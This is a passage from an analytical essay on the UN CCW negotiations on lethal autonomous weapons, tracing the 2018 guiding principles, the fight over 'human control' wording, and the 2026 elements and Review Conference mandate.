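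Principle (h) concerns wording, but it has a practical purpose and supports (b). If officials get used to saying that a weapon "decided" to fire, they may start to blame the machine and overlook the people who built, bought or deployed it.

Principle (g) is what remains of the argument over benefits, and people have read it differently. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement to the group, treats it as recognition that the technology can be used to uphold compliance with IHL. (The statement calls it principle (h) because states had since added an eleventh principle and changed the lettering.) But states had agreed only to consider this use, without agreeing that it would work. In his December essay for the United Nations, Gill paraphrased the principle as using the technology "in compliance with IHL", which makes the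 law a limit on the weapon and drops the suggestion that the weapon might help people obey the law.

### Responsibility in place of control

In a chair's summary annexed to the report, Gill wrote that delegations generally viewed human control as a "core concept" for taking the discussions forward. Many thought control over the critical functions was necessary for compliance with IHL, though some saw difficulties with the notion. In the part of the report adopted by consensus, "human control" appears only in descriptions of some states' proposals for a treaty or declaration. The principles refer instead to human responsibility and to a "chain of human command and control", which concerns military organisation and leaves open whether anyone can direct a particular weapon.

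The agreed text comes closest to requiring human control in a passage on human-machine interaction. It states that people must retain responsibility for the use of force, and that this "could extend" to intervening while a weapon operates, where compliance with IHL requires it, but only "to the extent possible or feasible". "Could" makes intervention optional, and the qualification makes it depend on engineering. If designers leave out a radio link, to save money or to hide the weapon from the enemy, intervention becomes infeasible and the commander has no duty under this passage to intervene. According to Gill's summary, delegations had said that the operator "must maintain the capacity to intervene", which would require engineers to make intervention possible.

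Suppose an army launches a drone to search a valley for enemy vehicles for six hours, with no way of calling it back. Four hours later, the drone destroys a vehicle. A named commander ordered the launch and will answer for the result. Lawyers have reviewed the drone, and engineers have assessed the risks and protected its software from hackers. The army can claim to have followed all ten principles. Under a treaty of the kind Austria, Brazil and Chile wanted, the launch could still be illegal if nobody had meaningful control over the choice of that vehicle, even if the commander accepted responsibility.

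This example assumes that IHL does not already forbid the launch, but states could not agree on whether it does. If the law requires a human judgement about each attack, as Davison of the ICRC argued, principle (a) indirectly requires human control and the missing words matter less. Principle (b) could also require more than it seems to, because it concerns responsibility for *decisions*, and a commander who never decided to hit that vehicle has arguably lost that responsibility. But states did not answer Brehm's question from April, whether the decision that counts is to attack a particular target or just to switch the weapon on. An army can therefore adopt the second, looser reading without contradicting the text.

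Acheson reported that American diplomats had called the phrase "meaningful human control" divisive and preferred to speak of judgment. It was therefore unlikely to survive a negotiation in which any member could object. Responsibility was easier to agree on because it was compatible with both a treaty and the status quo.

### Reactions, and Gill's defence

On 3 September 2018, UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the principles in a statement (United Nations, *Secretary-General welcomes consensus on possible guiding principles*, 2018). He hoped states could "build upon this achievement" and repeated his offer to support new measures to keep humans "at all times in control over the use of force", an idea that states had left out of their list.

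Wareham told Voice of America that the language was not binding and that delegates had "kicked the can down the road". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had wanted a mandate to negotiate a new protocol by the end of 2019. Its *Majority call to negotiate a new treaty* complained that states had managed only to continue the existing mandate to explore options. Acheson asked whether supporters of a treaty should take the matter to the UN General Assembly or another forum where five countries could not stop them. Opponents of such a move can quote principle (j), although states called the CCW "an appropriate framework" rather than the only one.

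Surber criticised both sides for delivering monologues instead of answering each other. She thought the campaigners' ethical case was weak where it relied on a machine's lack of compassion, because compassion plays little part when one soldier kills another. Her objection does not affect the legal case for human control, which depends on what a commander can know and stop.

The campaign was more positive by the time the treaty's members held their annual meeting in November. In *Statement on the Way Forward*, a speech published by Human Rights Watch, Wareham (2018) thanked Gill for a "substantive outcome". She called the principle on human responsibility "the most significant take-away" because it confirmed what delegates had been saying since 2013. The campaigners had good reason to praise the principle, since they could now try to hold states to its stricter reading. The members approved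 the group's report but cut the recommended ten days of talks in 2019 to seven. Some states had asked for twenty, and Russia had insisted on the cut, according to Boulanin and colleagues.

Gill defended the result in his *UN Chronicle* essay of 21 December 2018, calling it "a plus for the multilateral ethic at a challenging moment for global cooperation". He argued that the principles came with "building blocks" on characterization, human-machine interaction and the review of technology, and that states could use them to build any of the four policy options, including a legally binding one. He acknowledged that more work was needed to prevent arms races, a lower threshold for using force, and harm to civilians and soldiers.

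His argument is reasonable but incomplete. People drafting a treaty would need an agreed account of where humans can intervene, and the group now had one. But if the same building blocks fit every option, they are no reason to choose a treaty over doing nothing. Opposition from five governments held up a treaty, and the principles did not require any of them to change its policy.

Gill did fairly well against the modest goals he had set in April. He got the consensus report he wanted. The agreed text laid groundwork on human involvement by identifying six touch points, but the group still had no working definition of the weapons. The political options were clearer because they were now listed with the main proposals for each. He made less progress on his hope that states would keep evaluating the technology. The "lighthouse" that baffled delegates was apparently his attempt to provide for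 this, since his summary describes a technology review that could serve a "lighthouse function" by tracking relevant developments. In the agreed text, technology review appears only as part of the proposed political declaration, alongside a general wish to keep experts involved.

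## What became of the principles from 2019 to 2026

Gill stepped down as chair after 2018. In August 2019, under Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, the group added an eleventh principle, and in November the CCW's annual meeting endorsed all eleven. The principles were no longer described as "possible", but they were not binding.

States agreed in the new principle that human-machine interaction can take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, and that it should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with IHL. How much interaction a weapon needs depends on the setting and on what the weapon can do. The idea behind Gill's touch points thus entered the principles, but the new principle does not mention human control. A state could still argue that thorough testing and a trained commander were enough interaction. Russia and the United States had objected to references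 to human control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, an undated bulletin that appears to describe the August 2019 session.

The Review Conference of December 2021 produced no new rules and no mandate to negotiate any. The group's next task was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Stop Killer Robots, as the campaign now calls itself, said this fell "shockingly short" of what the world needed.

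### Drafting an instrument without deciding what it is

In November 2023 the CCW's members gave the group a more specific job, which was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Elements are the provisions that a treaty or declaration might contain. The phrase "without prejudging its nature" allowed states to draft these provisions together while disagreeing about whether they would ever become law.

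Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the work. The group met formally for thirty days between 2024 and 2026, and in den Bosch held many informal consultations in between. From August 2024 delegates worked on his "rolling text", a draft he revised throughout the talks. Stop Killer Robots pointed out that no state had to adopt the final version. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) states in its opening lines that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so any delegation could reopen a settled sentence even in the last week.

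The draft nevertheless gave supporters of a treaty a specific text to back. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 by the following August. After the final session, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including a majority of the CCW's members (70 of 128).

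### The text of September 2026

The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September, but the official date is 4 September because in den Bosch had proposed that evening to "stop the clock". The following week he presented the result to diplomats preparing the Review Conference and called it "monumental". The table compares the report with the 2018 principles, using his presentation and Human Rights Watch's account.

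| Subject | Principles of 2018 | Elements of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which weapons | No agreed description | A working characterization |
| The human role | People keep responsibility, within a human chain of command and control | Control and human judgement are necessary for compliance with the law |
| Unlawful weapons | No prohibition | Restrictions on systems that cannot comply with IHL |
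| Design and development | Assess and reduce risks at these stages | No reference to these stages |
| Ethics | "Relevant ethical perspectives" | No reference |
| Standing | "Without prejudice to the result of future discussions" | The same reservation |

The characterization is the clearest advance on 2018, when states could not agree on even a working definition. Robert in den Bosch read out the understandings behind it on the last day, according to an automatic UN transcript. They classify a system by what it "is capable of" doing. States had considered but not adopted definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function, so a manufacturer cannot take a weapon out of the category by advertising it for something else. The December 2025 draft had described systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. That wording is close to the broader of the definitions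 that delegates discussed in 2018, and far from China's proposal of that year, which would have exempted any weapon with an off switch.

In den Bosch also distinguished between kinds of target. If the people planning an attack pick out a particular enemy formation themselves, they have chosen a "specific group of targets", which apparently can take the weapon outside the characterization. If they name only a class of target and the machine decides which objects belong to it, the weapon meets the characterization. A drone that searches a valley for six hours for enemy vehicles would therefore count as a LAWS, a conclusion for which states had no shared basis in 2018.

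The talks were less clear about what a commander must do once a weapon counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. For most of the talks, the draft referred to "human judgement and control". In the last week the chair, Robert in den Bosch, changed this to "control and human judgment". Delegates explained why the order mattered in a debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Israel said that the old phrase could suggest "ongoing human control over the operation of the system". The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms were only one part of the controls that an armed force applies. Greece and Canada preferred the old wording but accepted the new one, Greece because the draft still made clear that people exercised the control.

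Turkey and in den Bosch both used the new word order afterwards. Human Rights Watch paraphrased the result as "human control and judgment", which puts "human" back before "control".

The ICRC made the most useful contribution to this debate. Its delegate said that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. This avoids Singapore's objection that nobody can intervene in the seconds available to an air defence system, because a commander can limit the effects beforehand, as with C-RAM. That is harder with a roaming drone. As the ICRC acknowledged, the measures in the draft also set no maximum area or duration. An army could therefore argue that choosing a valley and a six-hour period was enough control.

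### What the last week cost

Human Rights Watch named Russia and the United States among the states that had weakened widely supported provisions, but did not specify which government was responsible for each change. The text lost its references to design and development, its mention of ethics, and the words predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. On 2 September, Mexico had welcomed three of these four as a basis for human control and accountability, according to a UN transcript. Part of the idea remained in a requirement, reported by In den Bosch, that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects.

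States also narrowed the law the text refers to. Human Rights Watch wrote that the text had shrunk from all international law to IHL alone, while in den Bosch spoke of "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is slightly wider. Under either description, the text does not cover police or border guards, and neither did the principles in 2018.

The comparison with 2018 is therefore mixed. On design, development and ethics, states agreed to less than they had eight years earlier. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript.

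Turkey's statement on the final evening shows that a state could join the consensus while conceding very little. Its delegate listed six paragraphs containing the word "must" and said that each reflected only the duties a state already had. Turkey is not a party to the 1977 protocol that requires weapons reviews, so it took the paragraph on reviews as adding nothing to its obligations. It also said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

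### One verb in November

The report recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus what the group should do next. Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a treaty. According to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), they wanted a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 2028 instead, with fifteen days of negotiations each year.

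The conference opened on 16 November with a video message from Guterres, who asked for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Global Issues, *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'*, 2026). Nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating one, according to a Swissinfo report reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The United States and others opposed a mandate to negotiate. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia had blocked formal negotiations.

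The fullest account of the last night is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article by a treaty supporter, published by the advocacy group Lex International. According to Løvold, treaty supporters first gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", the phrase Guterres had used on Monday. By half past three both had been removed, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

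*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) confirms the verb, the 2028 deadline and the lack of any commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, welcomed it as a mandate to begin drafting.

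The choice of verb probably matters less than the night's argument suggests. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty. The object of the verb has also changed. Under the 2021 mandate the group was to elaborate "possible measures", under the 2023 mandate it was to formulate "elements of an instrument", and now it is to produce the instrument itself. Supporters of a treaty have more reason to worry about the words "by consensus" and about the instrument's unsettled legal force. Russia or the United States can insist in 2028 on a declaration, or on no instrument at all.

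### Was the CCW the right forum?

Gill had argued in 2018 that the CCW would keep the main military powers in the talks, and they stayed. Russia still saw no need for new rules, as in 2018, but it joined the consensus on the September report and called the convention the "best possible platform" for the subject. China and the United Kingdom also welcomed the report. A characterization these governments accepted matters more than one written by states with no such weapons.

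The alternatives also have weaknesses. The General Assembly votes by majority, and 163 countries supported a resolution on autonomous weapons there in October 2026, but its resolutions do not bind states. Russia voted against the resolutions of 2023 and 2024, and India, Gill's country, voted against the first, according to CIVICUS's *Killer robots*. Another alternative is voluntary agreements, such as those from the REAIM summits, which are meetings on military AI held outside the UN. More than 60 countries signed the summits' 2024 document, but only 35 of 85 participants signed the next one, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

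In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Creutz (2026) noted that consensus allows individual great powers to block decisions, which counts against Gill's position. Russia's praise for the forum can count against it too, because a government that sees no need for new restrictions has good reason to prefer the one body where it can veto them. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions faced a similar problem and negotiated treaties outside the CCW, in 1997 and 2008. The United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty, but more than a hundred other states did, and they gave up weapons that the CCW had allowed them to keep.

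Gill was right that the major military powers would discuss these weapons in the CCW. So far they have used it to describe the weapons and restate the law, and after eight more years of meetings, neither Russia nor the United States has accepted a new limit. Despite that record, the CCW is still the better choice if a treaty is mainly meant to restrain those powers, because a treaty without them would achieve little. But if the main aim is to set a standard that others can follow and that may put pressure on countries that don't join, waiting for Russia's consent has already delayed it by years.

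### Did the principles serve as building blocks?

The best evidence for Gill's other claim is that the subjects of 2026 resemble those of 2018. Delegates in 2018 worked on characterization, human involvement, weapons reviews, risk and accountability. The September text covers all five, mostly in more detail, and under its 2023 mandate the group had to build on its earlier conclusions. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) argues that a "ban or bust" view of success can hide the points on which states already agree, which supports Gill's method. Without years of work on such points, delegates in November would have had no shared text to propose as the basis for a protocol.

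But some of the principles did not stay in place, as building blocks should. The 2018 consensus included references to ethics and to design, yet a few governments were still able to remove them in one week. States attached almost the same reservation in 2026 as in 2018, so they can reopen the new elements too. Turkey accepted the September text but rejected using it as the basis for a treaty.

States that wanted weaker wording also used one of Gill's own blocks. The United Kingdom argued in the last week that focusing "too narrowly" on a single point in a weapon's life would miss other kinds of control. The sunrise slide follows the same reasoning, which is sound within limits. Gill had drawn the slide to show where people could exercise control, but the British delegate used the reasoning to support the change that separated "human" from "control".

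On balance, the claim holds only for drafting. The principles and the work around them gave later negotiators subjects, vocabulary and some sentences, but they did not make any government more willing to accept binding rules. Gill's remark that the building blocks would fit every policy option turned out to be true, which suited opponents of a treaty.

### Gill as technology envoy

Gill became the UN Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology in 2022, and since 2025 his title has been Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The job covers digital policy broadly, and autonomous weapons are a small part of his public remarks. In a 2023 conversation with the Carnegie Council, he still defended consensus, five years after the need for it had weakened his own draft.

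NDTV headlined its interview with Gill "AI Needs Rules, Not Panic. A Ban on All Killer Robots". The headline is not a quotation from him, and NDTV's summary of the interview, in which he compares AI to electricity and the steam engine, does not mention weapons. The first half of the headline sounds like his 2017 request that reporters not dramatize the issue. The second half would be a change if it reflects his view, because he never publicly backed a ban as chair. A ban on all lethal autonomous weapons would also go beyond the mix of prohibitions and restrictions that Guterres has requested.
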